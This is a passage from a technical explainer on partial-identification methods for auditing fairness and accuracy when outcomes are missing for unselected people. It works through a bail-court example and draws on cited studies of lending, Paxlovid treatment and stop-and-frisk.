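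Subtraction gives sharp bounds, both for measures such as squared error and for true and false positive rates, if the groups' unseen outcomes can vary separately. They can when the recorded features include group membership and the limits apply separately to each set of features. If one hidden difference must apply to both groups, subtraction can give bounds that are too wide for either kind of measure. In the running example, subtraction puts the gap in squared error between −0.031 and +0.071, while shared ratios put it between +0.005 and +0.035. In an appendix, Rambachan and colleagues instead describe subtraction as sharp for measures such as squared error but not for true and false positive rates, because a gap between such rates is a difference of two fractions.

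### What a breakdown value says

A breakdown value is the smallest ratio limit at which a conclusion is no longer guaranteed. Here the conclusion is that group B has the higher false positive rate, and the lower ratio limit is the reciprocal of the upper one. If the ratios may differ by group, the conclusion is guaranteed up to an upper limit of about 1.5, where group B's lowest possible rate is 33.5% and group A's highest is 33.3%. If the groups share their ratios, the breakdown value is about 2.3, at which nearly 94% of the detained high-risk defendants in each group would fail.

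The breakdown value also depends on the lower limit. If the analyst assumes that judges did not, on average, detain the safer people in any stratum of either group, every ratio is at least 1, and the breakdown value for group-specific ratios rises from about 1.5 to about 1.7.

At a breakdown value of 1.5, the gap disappears only in the least favourable arrangement, where the ratio of detained to released defendants' failure rates is high in some strata and low in others. If detained defendants were 1.5 times as likely to fail as released ones in every stratum of both groups, group B's false positive rate would still be about 7 points higher. The breakdown value does not measure how likely the least favourable arrangement is. To judge whether 1.5 is a lot, the analyst needs evidence about how much detained and released defendants differ. Rambachan and colleagues report a breakdown value for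 a gap in squared error between income groups at the Australian bank, and leave it to researchers to judge whether hidden selection of that size is plausible.

### Using records from before a treatment existed

Older records can sometimes supply the missing risk. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) studies whether doctors give a treatment equally often to patients in different groups who need it. It measures the "treatment rate among the needy", which is the share who receive the treatment among people who would have a bad outcome, such as death, without it. Unlike the error rates above, which concern a tool's recommendations, this rate concerns decisions people have already made.

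Nobody can observe this rate directly, because a treated patient's untreated outcome is unknown. But records from before the treatment became available show how often patients with each set of features died without it, and later records show who received it. To combine the two periods, Byun and colleagues assume that patients with the same recorded features have the same untreated risk in both. They also assume that, within each group, the needy have the same mix of recorded features before and after the treatment arrives.

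The combined records still do not show whether doctors treated the patients who needed it most. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50. Since only 10 patients would survive untreated, at least 40 of the treated must be needy. The treatment rate among the needy is therefore between 40/90 and 50/90, or 44% to 56%. More generally, if a share t of patients with the same features receive the treatment and a share m would die without it, the bounds are

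max(0, (t + m − 1)/m) ≤ treatment rate among the needy ≤ min(1, t/m)

These bounds allow any amount of hidden selection, but detailed features can narrow them. If t and m are both 30% overall, the bounds are 0% and 100%. But if both shares are 55% in one half of the patients and 5% in the other, at least 10% of the first half must be both treated and needy, which raises the overall lower bound to 17%.

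The bounds can be narrowed further with a limit, γ, on how strongly doctors' decisions depend on the untreated outcome. For patients with the same features, let p₁ be the chance of treatment for those who would die without it and p₀ the chance for those who would survive. Byun and colleagues require p₀/p₁ to lie between 1/γ and γ. Since t = m × p₁ + (1 − m) × p₀, this gives

t / [m + γ(1 − m)] ≤ p₁ ≤ t / [m + (1 − m)/γ]

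The tighter of the two sets of bounds then applies to each set of features. This γ restricts a ratio of probabilities, while Λ in the marginal sensitivity model restricts a ratio of odds, so their values are not interchangeable.

They applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using a US database of 18,438,581 patients from 76 data-sharing centres, 7,149,421 of whom had confirmed COVID-19. The analysis covered outpatients who had tested positive and were eligible for the drug. Without a limit on hidden selection, the bounds were uninformative. The lower bound was zero because deaths were rare, and the upper bound was 100% because treatment was more likely than death.

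With the limit, the interval for Black patients lay entirely below the interval for White patients up to a γ of 1.11, and below the interval for Asian patients up to 1.21. Up to those values, Black patients who would have died without Paxlovid were less likely to receive it than their White and Asian counterparts. Checking whether two intervals overlap allows hidden selection to work in opposite directions in the two groups, like the group-specific ratios in the running example.

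These breakdown values are low partly because death is rare. When m is close to zero, the bounds on p₁ are roughly t/γ and γt, so two groups' intervals are disjoint only if γ² is less than the ratio of the higher treatment rate to the lower. Ignoring sampling error, a breakdown value of 1.11 corresponds to one group receiving the treatment about 1.23 times as often as the other.

To judge these values, Byun and colleagues compared them with the effect of diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19. They trained a model to predict treatment and changed each patient's recorded diabetes status, which altered the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that the disparities would remain unless some unrecorded factor were more influential than diabetes. For the comparison between Black and White patients, the value is 1.11, only slightly above 1.09. Several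 unrecorded factors, each weaker than diabetes, could together exceed it.

A court with similar data would be better placed, because it also sees the outcomes of the people it releases. Suppose an earlier policy had released everyone, and 45% of high-risk defendants in group A had failed to appear. If their risk has not changed, 180 of the current 400 would fail to appear if all were released. Of those actually released, 80 failed to appear, so 100 of the 200 detained would haveails to appear if released, and the outcome ratio is 1.25. The court would then have an exact figure instead of bounds, but only under the assumption of unchanged risk.

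### Unfairness that remains after adjustment

An organisation might try to remove a gap between groups, rather than measure it, by giving each group its own threshold. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that thresholds that equalise error rates among people with recorded outcomes may leave those rates unequal in the whole population. The remaining gap can disadvantage the same group that past decisions did.

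In the running example, the false positive rate among released defendants is 21.1% in group A and 25.0% in group B. The court could equalise these rates by flagging a random 84.2% of the high-risk defendants in group B instead of all of them. But under selection on observables, the false positive rate among all defendants would then be 30.8% in group A and 33.7% in group B, a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 9.2 before the adjustment.

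The remaining gap is the difference between the two groups' errors. After the adjustment, the rate among released defendants is 9.7 points too low for group A and 12.6 points too low for group B, because judges released a smaller share of group B's high-risk defendants. This happens even without unmeasured selection. If both groups share the same ratios, limited to between 1/2 and 2, the adjusted gap runs from −1.0 to +4.4 points, so the court cannot be sure that group B is still worse off.

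Kallus and Zhou explain this by a "disparate benefit of the doubt". Suppose a lender has funded good payers with low credit scores in one group, but only those with high scores in another. A threshold based on funded borrowers will then be too strict for the second group, because many of its good payers have lower scores than the funded ones. In the strong form of their condition, funded good payers score lower than good payers overall in one group and higher in the other. Because lenders usually prefer high scores in every group, Kallus and Zhou also prove a weaker version in which selection shifts scores in the same direction in both groups, but further in one.

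They illustrate the weaker version with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. The lender's past approvals depended only on the number of bank accounts, the number of late payments and group membership, so selection on observables held. When an adjustment gave funded good payers in both groups the same approval rate, at any level from 58% to 95%, good payers in the disadvantaged group still had a lower approval rate than those in the other group across the full population.

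Kallus and Zhou's main application uses records from New York City's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They then set thresholds so that, among people police had stopped, the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent people of each race. After reweighting the data to match the city's population by precinct and race, they estimated the following rates.

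| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Innocent people wrongly targeted, citywide estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalising both kinds of error reduced the disparities but did not remove them. The citywide estimates then ranged from 15% for white residents to 22% for White Hispanic residents.

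Thresholds based on the reweighted data can be fair in the full population only under selection on observables. Kallus and Zhou note that this assumption can fail in lending because of applicants' outside offers. The citywide estimates also assume that, within each precinct and race, stopped people resemble other residents in every other feature. This is a strong assumption because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion.

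### Alternatives that are better whatever the missing outcomes

A regulator may want to know whether another tool would be fairer without being less accurate, which also matters in some legal tests of discrimination. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Liu, Molinari and Velez, formalises this question with a fairness-accuracy frontier. Every tool has an average loss in each of two groups and a fairness gap between them. A tool is on the frontier if no other tool that uses the same features does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

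Missing outcomes make it difficult to tell whether a tool is on the frontier, because they affect both its own losses and those of every competing tool. Liu, Molinari and Velez solve this problem without restricting selection for one important case, in which the outcome is yes or no, the loss is the share of wrong classifications, and fairness means demographic parity. The fairness gap then depends only on whom each tool flags, so the missing outcomes affect only the two error rates.

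One solution is to fill in every missing outcome as if the existing tool had been right. This means assuming that a detained defendant would have failed to appear if the tool flagged them, and would have come to court if it did not. This is the hardest case for any competing tool. A person's outcome affects the comparison only when the two tools disagree about that person, and in those cases the assumption gives the existing tool the greatest possible advantage in both groups at once.

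If the existing tool is off the frontier even in this case, it is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez also prove the stronger result that a single alternative then makes fewer errors in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, without increasing the fairness gap. They show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement for the group that gains less. The search involves only two unknown numbers, and the resulting tool does not need a person's group as an input.

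For example, suppose the court's existing tool flags all high-risk defendants and also low-risk defendants with no recorded job. Group A has 100 of these low-risk defendants, of whom judges released 90 and 9 failed to appear. Group B has 150, of whom judges released 120 and 12 failed to appear. An alternative tool flags only the high-risk defendants. Of the 100 in group A, it is right about the 81 who were released and came to court, wrong about the 9 who failed to appear, and at worst wrong about all 10 who were detained. It therefore makes at least 81 − 9 − 10 = 62 fewer errors than the existing tool in group A and, by the same reasoning, at least 108 − 12 − 30 = 66 fewer in group B. The gap between the groups in the share flagged also falls from 15 points to 10.

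The same test cannot rule out the simpler tool. If every detained high-risk defendant would fail and every detained low-risk defendant would appear, no tool that uses only the strata makes fewer errors in either group. In general, a competitor can pass the test only if the records show that the existing tool is wrong about more than half of all the people with some set of features, including those whose outcomes are unseen. Courts that detain many defendants will rarely have such records.

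Limiting the ratio makes the test easier to pass. Flagging nobody makes fewer errors than flagging the high-risk stratum if the high-risk outcome ratio is below 1.5 in group A and below about 1.36 in group B. If the analyst can defend an upper limit of 1.35 for both groups, flagging nobody is more accurate for both and removes the gap in the share flagged. This comparison, like the earlier ones, counts both kinds of error equally.

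The theorem has further conditions that the running example does not meet. It requires every set of features to include people from both groups, with some recorded failures and some recorded successes. It also rules out features that divide people into a few large strata, although direct comparisons between two tools, like those above, do not need this condition. Liu, Molinari and Velez are still developing a statistical test for unrestricted selection.

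## Estimating the bounds from a finite sample

The intervals so far are calculated as if the failure rates of 10% and 40% were exact, but these rates come from only 500 and 200 released defendants, and another year's cases would give somewhat different figures. Real records also rarely fall into two strata. A bank may hold dozens of features on each applicant, so few applicants match on all of them, and the analyst has to estimate the selection probability π₁(x) and the selected outcome rate μ₁(x) with statistical models. Errors in these models carry over into the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues reduce this effect with debiased machine learning, which corrects the models' predictions using outcomes from cases left out when fitting the models.

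### Corrected pseudo-outcomes

In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps.

1. Split the cases at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit one model for the selection probability, using everyone, and another for the outcome rate, using only selected people. Call their predictions π̂₁ and μ̂₁, and write π̂₀ for 1 − π̂₁.
3. On the second part, use these predictions to calculate a "pseudo-outcome" for each person.
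4. Average the pseudo-outcomes to get a bound for the population, or regress them on the recorded features to get a bound on the risk of each kind of person.

The pseudo-outcome combines two quantities:

φ_A = μ̂₁ + D × (Y − μ̂₁) / π̂₁

φ_B = (1 − D) × μ̂₁ + D × (Y − μ̂₁) × π̂₀ / π̂₁

Their averages estimate A and B from Section 2, where A is the outcome rate under selection on observables and B is the part of A that unselected people contribute. The pseudo-outcome for the upper bound is therefore φ_A + (Γmax − 1) × φ_B, and the one for the lower bound uses Γmin instead of Γmax. The zeros recorded in the database for detained defendants don't affect the calculation, because the terms that contain Y are multiplied by D, which is 0 for these defendants.

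The table applies the formulas to the running example with limits of 1/2 and 2, using the court's own rates as the predictions.

| Defendants | Number | Pseudo-outcome, lower bound | Pseudo-outcome, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, detained | 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Low-risk, released, appeared | 450 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Low-risk, released, failed to appear | 50 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| High-risk, detained | 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
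| High-risk, released, appeared | 120 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| High-risk, released, failed to appear | 80 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Total over all defendants | 1,000 | 175 | 310 |

The totals match the 175 and 310 failures from Section 2. Pseudo-outcomes are meaningful only when averaged. A single one can be negative or greater than 1, and it gives no useful information about the person it belongs to.

The paper's methods section gives the correct formula, but its description of the application to loans prints the multiplier as Γmax instead of Γmax − 1. Using Γmax would give the court an outcome rate of 31.0% at a limit of 1, instead of the correct 22.0%.

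The split matters because a flexible model can fit the cases it learns from too closely. Its errors on those cases are then too small, which makes the correction based on them too weak. Splitting leaves only half the data for each task, so analysts usually rotate the parts, which is called cross-fitting. With five parts, the analyst fits the models on four, calculates pseudo-outcomes on the fifth, and repeats until every person has one.

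### Why the two errors multiply

Suppose the models estimate that high-risk defendants have a 55% chance of release and that 35% of those released fail, when the true figures are 50% and 40%. With Γmax = 2, substituting the estimates into the formula for the upper bound gives 35% × 1.45 = 50.8%, but the correct bound is 60.0%. Averaging the pseudo-outcomes gives 59.1%.

To see why, take the average of φ_A among people with the same features. It is μ̂₁ + (π₁/π̂₁) × (μ₁ − μ̂₁), so its error is

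(π₁ − π̂₁) × (μ₁ − μ̂₁) / π̂₁

The error in φ_B is the same, so the total error in the upper bound is Γmax times this expression. In the example, the total error is 2 × (−0.05) × 0.05 / 0.55, or −0.9 percentage points.

The correction term measures the outcome model's mistakes on selected people and scales them up with the selection model. If the selection model is right, so is the scaling, and the correction removes the mistakes. If the outcome model is right, its mistakes average zero, so a wrong selection model adds no bias. Bias remains only where both models are wrong about the same people.

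This makes it possible to use methods whose error shrinks slowly as data grows, such as random forests. For population averages such as accuracy, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks with n cases. That happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so each model can be much less accurate than the final estimate.

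For the bounds on individual risk, Rambachan and colleagues compare their estimator with an "oracle", the same regression run with the true π₁(x) and μ₁(x). The estimator does almost as well, apart from a term that depends on the product of errors. The printed theorem multiplies this term by Γmax − 1, which would make it vanish when Γmax is 1. The calculation above shows that the term does not vanish there, but the mistake does not affect the rate of convergence. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the required stability condition holds for linear smoothers, which are methods that predict a weighted average of the outcomes, and conjecture that it holds more widely.

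The formulas also ignore the cap at 100%. The cap creates a kink in the upper bound where Γmax × μ₁(x) reaches 1, but the correction relies on the bound changing smoothly with μ₁(x). For bounds from instrumental variables, which have similar kinks, Rambachan and colleagues replace the minimum of several quantities with a smooth curve. For p quantities, the curve lies below the true minimum by at most log(p)/α, where the analyst chooses α. The cap involves the minimum of two quantities, so an α of 100 keeps the gap under 0.7 percentage points. Because the curve makes the upper bound too low, a cautious analyst would add the gap back.

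### The third split for true and false positive rates

Averages of pseudo-outcomes estimate the bounds on accuracy, squared error, calibration and precision. The bounds on true and false positive rates come from solving linear-fractional programs, and the limits in those programs depend on μ₁(x), which must be estimated. Rambachan and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts. They use the first part to compute π̂₁ and μ̂₁, as before. They regress φ_A on the recorded features in the second part to get a new estimate of μ₁(x), which sets the limits for each person. They then solve the program on the third part, choosing a difference δ within those limits for every unselected person.

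The Charnes–Cooper change of variables turns this into a linear program with one variable for each person and one more for the scale. If a bank has 30,000 applications, the third part holds 10,000 and the program has 10,001 variables, a size that standard software handles routinely. A regression on pseudo-outcomes can predict a negative outcome rate for some people. Multiplying a negative rate by the ratio limits puts the lower limit above the upper one, which leaves the program with no solution, so the analyst has to trim such predictions first.

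Error in the estimated limits enters these bounds directly, without being multiplied by a second error, so they can converge more slowly than the bounds on accuracy. Rambachan and colleagues prove how fast they converge, but do not show that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which the usual confidence intervals require.

For an ordinary true positive rate, the cut-off rule from Section 4 avoids this problem because it determines in advance which limit applies to each person. The upper bound is then a ratio of two averages of pseudo-outcomes, 0.240/0.295 in the running example, and textbook formulas give its standard error. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points for the upper bound of 81.4% and 4.0 percentage points for the lower bound of 63.2%. The full program is still useful for measures such as the average score among people who would fail, where the analyst does not know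 the cut-off in advance.

### How well the estimators worked in simulations

Rambachan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true bounds. Selection depended on 20 features and the outcome on 25. The outcome was three-quarters as common among unselected people as among similar selected people, and the limits on this ratio were 2/3 and 3/2.

For the upper bound on individual risk, they compared their estimator with the oracle and with simple substitution, which used neither a split nor pseudo-outcomes. With 5,000 cases and 500 features, their estimator's average squared error was 1.9% above the oracle's, and simple substitution's was 18.4% above. Simple substitution was competitive at 1,000 cases, but its error barely fell as the sample grew. The comparison cannot show how much each refinement contributes, because simple substitution lacked both. All three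 methods used the lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors. The lasso is not a linear smoother, so their estimator's good result is some evidence for the conjecture that the theory extends beyond linear smoothers.

The next table gives the results for the bounds on a true positive rate, averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Cases | Upper bound: average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Lower bound: average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation |
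|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.545 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.504 | −0.003 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.544 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.504 | −0.004 | 0.010 |
| 2,500 | 0.544 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.504 | −0.003 | 0.007 |

Only the upper bound's bias converges quickly to zero, although the paper says this of the bias in general. The lower bound's bias stays at 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at every sample size tested. This bias is small and errs on the safe side, since it makes the interval slightly too wide. But by 2,500 cases it is nearly half the standard deviation, and in a much larger sample it would account for most of the error if it did not shrink.

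In the simulations, nominal 95% confidence intervals around the lower bound on squared error and the upper bound on accuracy contained the true bound in 93.4% to 95.0% of the datasets. The estimated standard error of 0.008 for squared error at 2,500 cases looks like a misprint. It is twice the actual spread of the estimates, 0.004, and intervals that wide would almost never have missed the true bound.

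The simulated conditions were favourable, since the formulas imply that about 95% of people had a selection probability between 27% and 73%. A bank that funds only 5% of some kinds of applicant would observe far fewer outcomes for them, and the simulations do not show how the method would perform in that case.

### Sampling error at the ends of the interval

The spread of the pseudo-outcomes gives a standard error for each bound. If the court's 1,000 defendants are a random sample of the cases it handles, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the lower bound of 17.5% and 2.4 percentage points for the upper bound of 31.0%.

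An analyst can ask for a confidence interval that contains the whole range from 17.5% to 31.0%, or for one that contains the true outcome rate, wherever in that range it lies. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed the second kind, which is shorter. As *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) sets out, it runs from

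lower estimate − Z × its standard error

to

upper estimate + Z × its standard error

and for 95% confidence Z solves

Φ(Z + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−Z) = 0.95

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the width is the distance between the two estimated bounds. When the bounds are far apart, Z is 1.645, the value for a one-sided test, because a true rate at the upper bound can be excluded from the interval only by an error in estimating that bound. Z is 1.96 when the bounds coincide, since the true rate can then fall outside the interval on either side. Z drops quickly as the width grows, reaching about 1.68 at a width of one standard error.

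In the running example, Z is 1.645 and the confidence interval is 15.3% to 35.0%. Using 1.96 at both ends gives 14.9% to 35.8%, and intervals built this way contain the whole range between the true bounds at least 95% of the time. When the bounds are far apart, the Imbens–Manski interval is guaranteed to contain the whole range only about 90% of the time, since each end can miss 5% of the time. Writers often confuse covering the true value with covering the whole range. The 2025 paper describes the Imbens–Manski interval as containing the whole range at the stated level, and Rambachan and colleagues cite it as a method for covering that range.

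Molinari explains why always using 1.645 can fail. For any fixed width, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but at every sample size some intervals are short enough to bring coverage close to 90%. An analyst who sets ratio limits of 1 and 1.01 would have this problem.

The Imbens–Manski formula also depends on an implicit assumption of "superefficiency", which Stoye (2009) identified in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. It means that when the true interval is very short, the analyst can estimate its width with more than the usual precision. In a draft of the same paper, Stoye (2007) found that Imbens and Manski's other assumptions could be weakened but this one was still needed. Ratio limits suit this assumption because the estimated width is (Γmax − Γmin) times the estimate of B, so its error shrinks with the width as the limits approach each other.

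When an analyst estimates the two ends separately, the condition is harder to defend, and the estimated lower bound can even exceed the upper bound. In one of the behavioural experiments reanalysed in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), the estimated lower bound is 0.343 and the upper bound is 0.331. The paper's method still returns an interval, from 0.318 to 0.356. *On the power properties of inference for parameters with interval identified sets* (2024) describes two alternatives that Stoye also offered. One does not require superefficiency. The other treats the two ends jointly and is, Stoye argues, the shortest interval with correct coverage.

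### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

A 95% confidence level depends on the true ratio lying within the analyst's limits. Suppose the limits are 1/2 and 2, but detained defendants would fail at 2.2 times the rate of similar released ones, which makes the true outcome rate 32.8%. The table shows what happens as the court collects more cases with the same proportions.

| Defendants | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the interval contains 32.8% |
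|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.3% to 35.0% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 16.8% to 32.3% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 17.3% to 31.4% | Almost none |

As the sample grows, the interval approaches 17.5% to 31.0%. In the small sample, the allowance for sampling error happened to make up for most of the error in Γ. With 100,000 defendants, the analyst would report a narrower interval that almost certainly excludes the true value.

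Sampling error matters little in large lending datasets. It would widen the Australian bank's interval from Section 2, which was 2.0% to 3.3% with ratio limits of 1 and 2, by only about a tenth of a percentage point at each end. Raising the upper ratio limit from 2 to 2.1 would raise the upper end by slightly more than that.

### When a hard cut-off leaves nothing to multiply

All these estimators divide by π̂₁, so they require strict overlap, meaning that everyone's selection probability exceeds some fixed positive minimum. If a bank funds 2% of the applicants with certain features, each of those loans gets a weight of 50, and a single default can visibly move the bound.

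If a credit model rejects everyone with a score below 660, there are no borrowers below 660 whose default rate Γ could multiply. The calculation may still run, because a model fitted to borrowers above the cut-off will predict a default rate for a score of 600, and software can replace a selection probability of zero with 1% to avoid dividing by zero. The result is an extrapolation, whatever the value of Γ.

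In the region without loans, the analyst can still use worst-case bounds, which require no assumptions about default rates there but are wide. In the LendingClub data from Section 1, 46% of applications scored below the 660 cut-off. Suppose every application above the cut-off had the average figures for those scores, a 25% chance of funding and a 16% default rate if funded. Ratio limits of 1 and 2 above the cut-off and worst-case bounds below it would put the overall default rate between about 9% and 61%. The ratio limits account for about 6 points of that width, and the region without loans for the other 46.

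Another option is to narrow the target population and report bounds only for applicants who score 660 or more. These bounds may be enough for a lender that will keep rejecting everyone else, but they are useless to one that wants to know whether it could safely lower the cut-off.

A third response is to assume that risk changes gradually with the score. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study how to judge a proposed decision rule from records that a different rule produced. They assume Lipschitz smoothness, which limits how fast the average outcome can change with the features, and use it to derive bounds for the region without overlap. The bounds have a simple closed form and converge to the sharp bounds if the assumption holds. On two partly simulated datasets, they were valid and tighter than bounds that didn't use the assumption.

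An analyst working with selective labels has to combine a smoothness assumption with a ratio limit, because unmeasured selection also affects the outcome rate at the cut-off itself. Suppose a lender funds half of the applicants who score 660, and 8% of those borrowers default. The default rate for all applicants at that score is between 8% and 12% if the unfunded applicants would default at one to two times the borrowers' rate. If the overall rate can change by at most 0.1 percentage points for each point of score, it is between 7% and 13% at a score of 650, and between 2% and 18% at 600. If the lender can also defend the assumption that risk never falls as scores fall, the lower bound stays at 8% at both scores.

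The smoothness limit has the same weakness as Γ. Repayment data from loans above the cut-off can show that a limit of 0.1 points is too small there, but unless the lender approves some applicants below the cut-off at random, no repayment data can show that 0.1 is large enough for the people the lender has always refused.

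## Evidence on how large the outcome ratio could be

An analyst cannot determine the outcome ratio from selective records alone, because it compares recorded outcomes with missing ones. In the running example, the court's records are equally consistent with an average ratio of 0 and one of 3.3, at which all 300 detained defendants would fail. To defend narrower limits on the ratio, the analyst needs outcomes from another source or knowledge of how cases were assigned to decision-makers.

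Much of this evidence comes as an estimate of the overall outcome rate. In the example, such an estimate converts to a ratio as follows:

Average outcome ratio = (overall outcome rate − 13%) / 9%

The 13% comes from the recorded failures, and the 9% is B from Section 2.

An average ratio is weaker than a limit, because a limit has to hold for every set of recorded features. An average of 1.5 means 135 failures among the detained, which could come from a ratio of 1.5 in both strata, or from 5.5 in the low-risk stratum and 1 in the high-risk one. Evidence broken down by recorded features is therefore more useful than a single figure for the whole court.

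### Bounds from lenient judges

Suppose the court assigns defendants at random to two groups of judges, one lenient and one strict. The invented figures below add up to the totals in the running example.

| Judges | Stratum | Defendants | Released | Released and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Low-risk | 300 | 290 | 30 |
| Lenient | High-risk | 200 | 160 | 70 |
| Strict | Low-risk | 300 | 210 | 20 |
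| Strict | High-risk | 200 | 40 | 10 |

The lenient judges release 90% of their 500 defendants, and 20% of the 500 are released and fail. The outcome rate in their caseload is therefore between 20%, if none of the 10% they detain would fail on release, and 30%, if all of them would. Random assignment gives both groups of judges the same mix of defendants, apart from chance, so this range applies to the whole court. The average outcome ratio then lies between 0.78 and 1.89. From the strict judges' records alone, the outcome rate could be anywhere from 6% to 56%.

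The assignment of judges is an instrumental variable of the kind mentioned in Section 2. For judge z and features x, write λ(x, z) for the share of defendants who are released and fail, and κ(x, z) for the share detained. Then

λ(x, z) ≤ μ*(x) ≤ λ(x, z) + κ(x, z)

This holds for every judge, so the analyst can take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Rambachan and colleagues subtract μ₁(x) from both bounds and divide by π₀(x) to get bounds on the difference δ(x).

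Applying the formula to each stratum gives an outcome rate of 10.0% to 13.3% for low-risk defendants and 35% to 55% for high-risk ones. The outcome ratio is therefore between 1 and 3 in the low-risk stratum and between 0.75 and 1.75 in the high-risk stratum. The court-wide average does not show this difference, so an analyst who relied on it and set an upper limit of 1.89 for both strata could exclude the true ratio for low-risk defendants, which may be as high as 3. With separate limits for each stratum, the tool's precision lies between 35% and 55%, compared with 30% to 60% under limits of 1/2 and 2.

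Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers*, let the analyst narrow such bounds by assuming a limit on a person's chance of failing given everything the judge saw, recorded or not. If no high-risk defendant had more than an 80% chance of failing given that information, the detained fifth of the lenient judges' high-risk caseload can add at most 16 points to the outcome rate instead of 20, and the upper limit on the ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.55. The 80% limit is an assumption about detained defendants, whose outcomes nobody observed.

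The bounds don't hold if assignment isn't random. If lenient judges mostly sit in sessions that handle minor charges, the range of 20% to 30% describes only those sessions. The bounds also don't hold if judges influence defendants other than by releasing them. Chen and colleagues regard it as trivially true that judges have no other influence, because the recorded outcome depends only on the decision and the true outcome. That is correct only if release means the same thing whichever judge grants it. A lenient judge may release more people because she adds supervision, in which case her records show how often supervised defendants fail.

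When a court has many judges with small caseloads, the bounds estimated from each judge's cases are noisy. The highest lower bound then tends to be too high and the lowest upper bound too low, so the estimated interval can be too narrow.

This method is less useful to lenders. A bank that decides by software has no lenient loan officers, and even if an officer approves everyone, outcomes are missing for applicants who decline the loan. If half of them decline, the interval is at least 50 percentage points wide. Rambachan and colleagues mention another possible instrument, the timing of changes in banking regulations across US states, which Blattner and Nelson used in a 2021 study of mortgage lending. Such an instrument narrows the bounds only if most applicants get loans at some value of the instrument.

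### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* compares a tool with human decision makers using contraction, a method that doesn't estimate the outcome ratio. Contraction starts with the caseload of the most lenient judges, which has the fewest missing outcomes. It removes released defendants, riskiest first according to the tool, until the release rate matches that of the stricter judges. The analyst then counts the failures among those still released and divides by the lenient judges' whole caseload.

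In the example, the lenient judges released 450 of their 500 defendants, and the strict judges released 50% of theirs. To match the strict judges' rate, the analyst removes all 160 high-risk defendants from the released group, along with 40 low-risk ones chosen at random because the tool gives all low-risk defendants the same score. Of the 250 who remain, about 26 failed, or 5.2% of the 500. Among the strict judges' defendants, 6.0% were released and failed, so the tool appears to do better at the same release rate.

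This comparison assumes that the tool would also have detained all 50 people the lenient judges detained. But 10 of them are low-risk defendants, whom the tool would treat like any other low-risk defendant. If the tool released 250 of the 300 low-risk defendants at random, between 5.0% and 6.7% of the caseload would be released and fail, depending on how many of those 10 would have failed if released. The strict judges' 6.0% falls inside that range, so we cannot tell from the records whether the tool or the strict judges would do better.

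Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to lack of identification, meaning that the data are consistent with several failure rates, while contraction gives only one. The original paper acknowledged that its estimate could be biased and bounded the bias. Contraction also cannot estimate failure rates at release rates above that of the most lenient judge, because it can only remove people from the released group.

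### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released everyone, the failure rate in her caseload would be the overall outcome rate, and the analyst would need no bounds. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimate the failure rate such a judge would have. They plot the failure rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, fit a line or a smooth curve, and take its value at a release rate of 100%.

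In the example, the strict judges released 50% of defendants, and 12.0% of those released failed. The lenient judges released 90%, and 22.2% of those released failed. A straight line through these two failure rates reaches 24.8% at a release rate of 100%, which implies an average outcome ratio of 1.31. The share of all defendants who were released and failed rises from 6% to 20% between the two groups of judges. A straight line through those shares fits the data equally well, but it reaches 23.5% at a release rate of 100%, which implies a ratio of 1.17. Both estimates lie within the bounds of 20% to 30%, and the records give no basis for choosing between them.

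Arnold and colleagues state that their estimate is right only if the chosen form is accurate near a release rate of 100%. Their main version is a local linear regression, which relies mostly on judges with high release rates and gives more weight to those whose failure rates are precisely estimated. They had to extrapolate only a fairly short distance in their New York City bail records, where some judges released 85% of defendants or more. But the defendants whom even lenient judges detain could be much riskier than the trend suggests. If every defendant whom the lenient judges in the example detained would fail, the curve turns up sharply at the end and reaches 30%.

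The method does not require judges to agree on a ranking of defendants, so a strict judge may release some people whom a lenient judge would detain. It does require that the assignment of defendants to judges be as good as random. In New York this was true only among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the regressions adjust for court and time. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through release, which is not true by definition.

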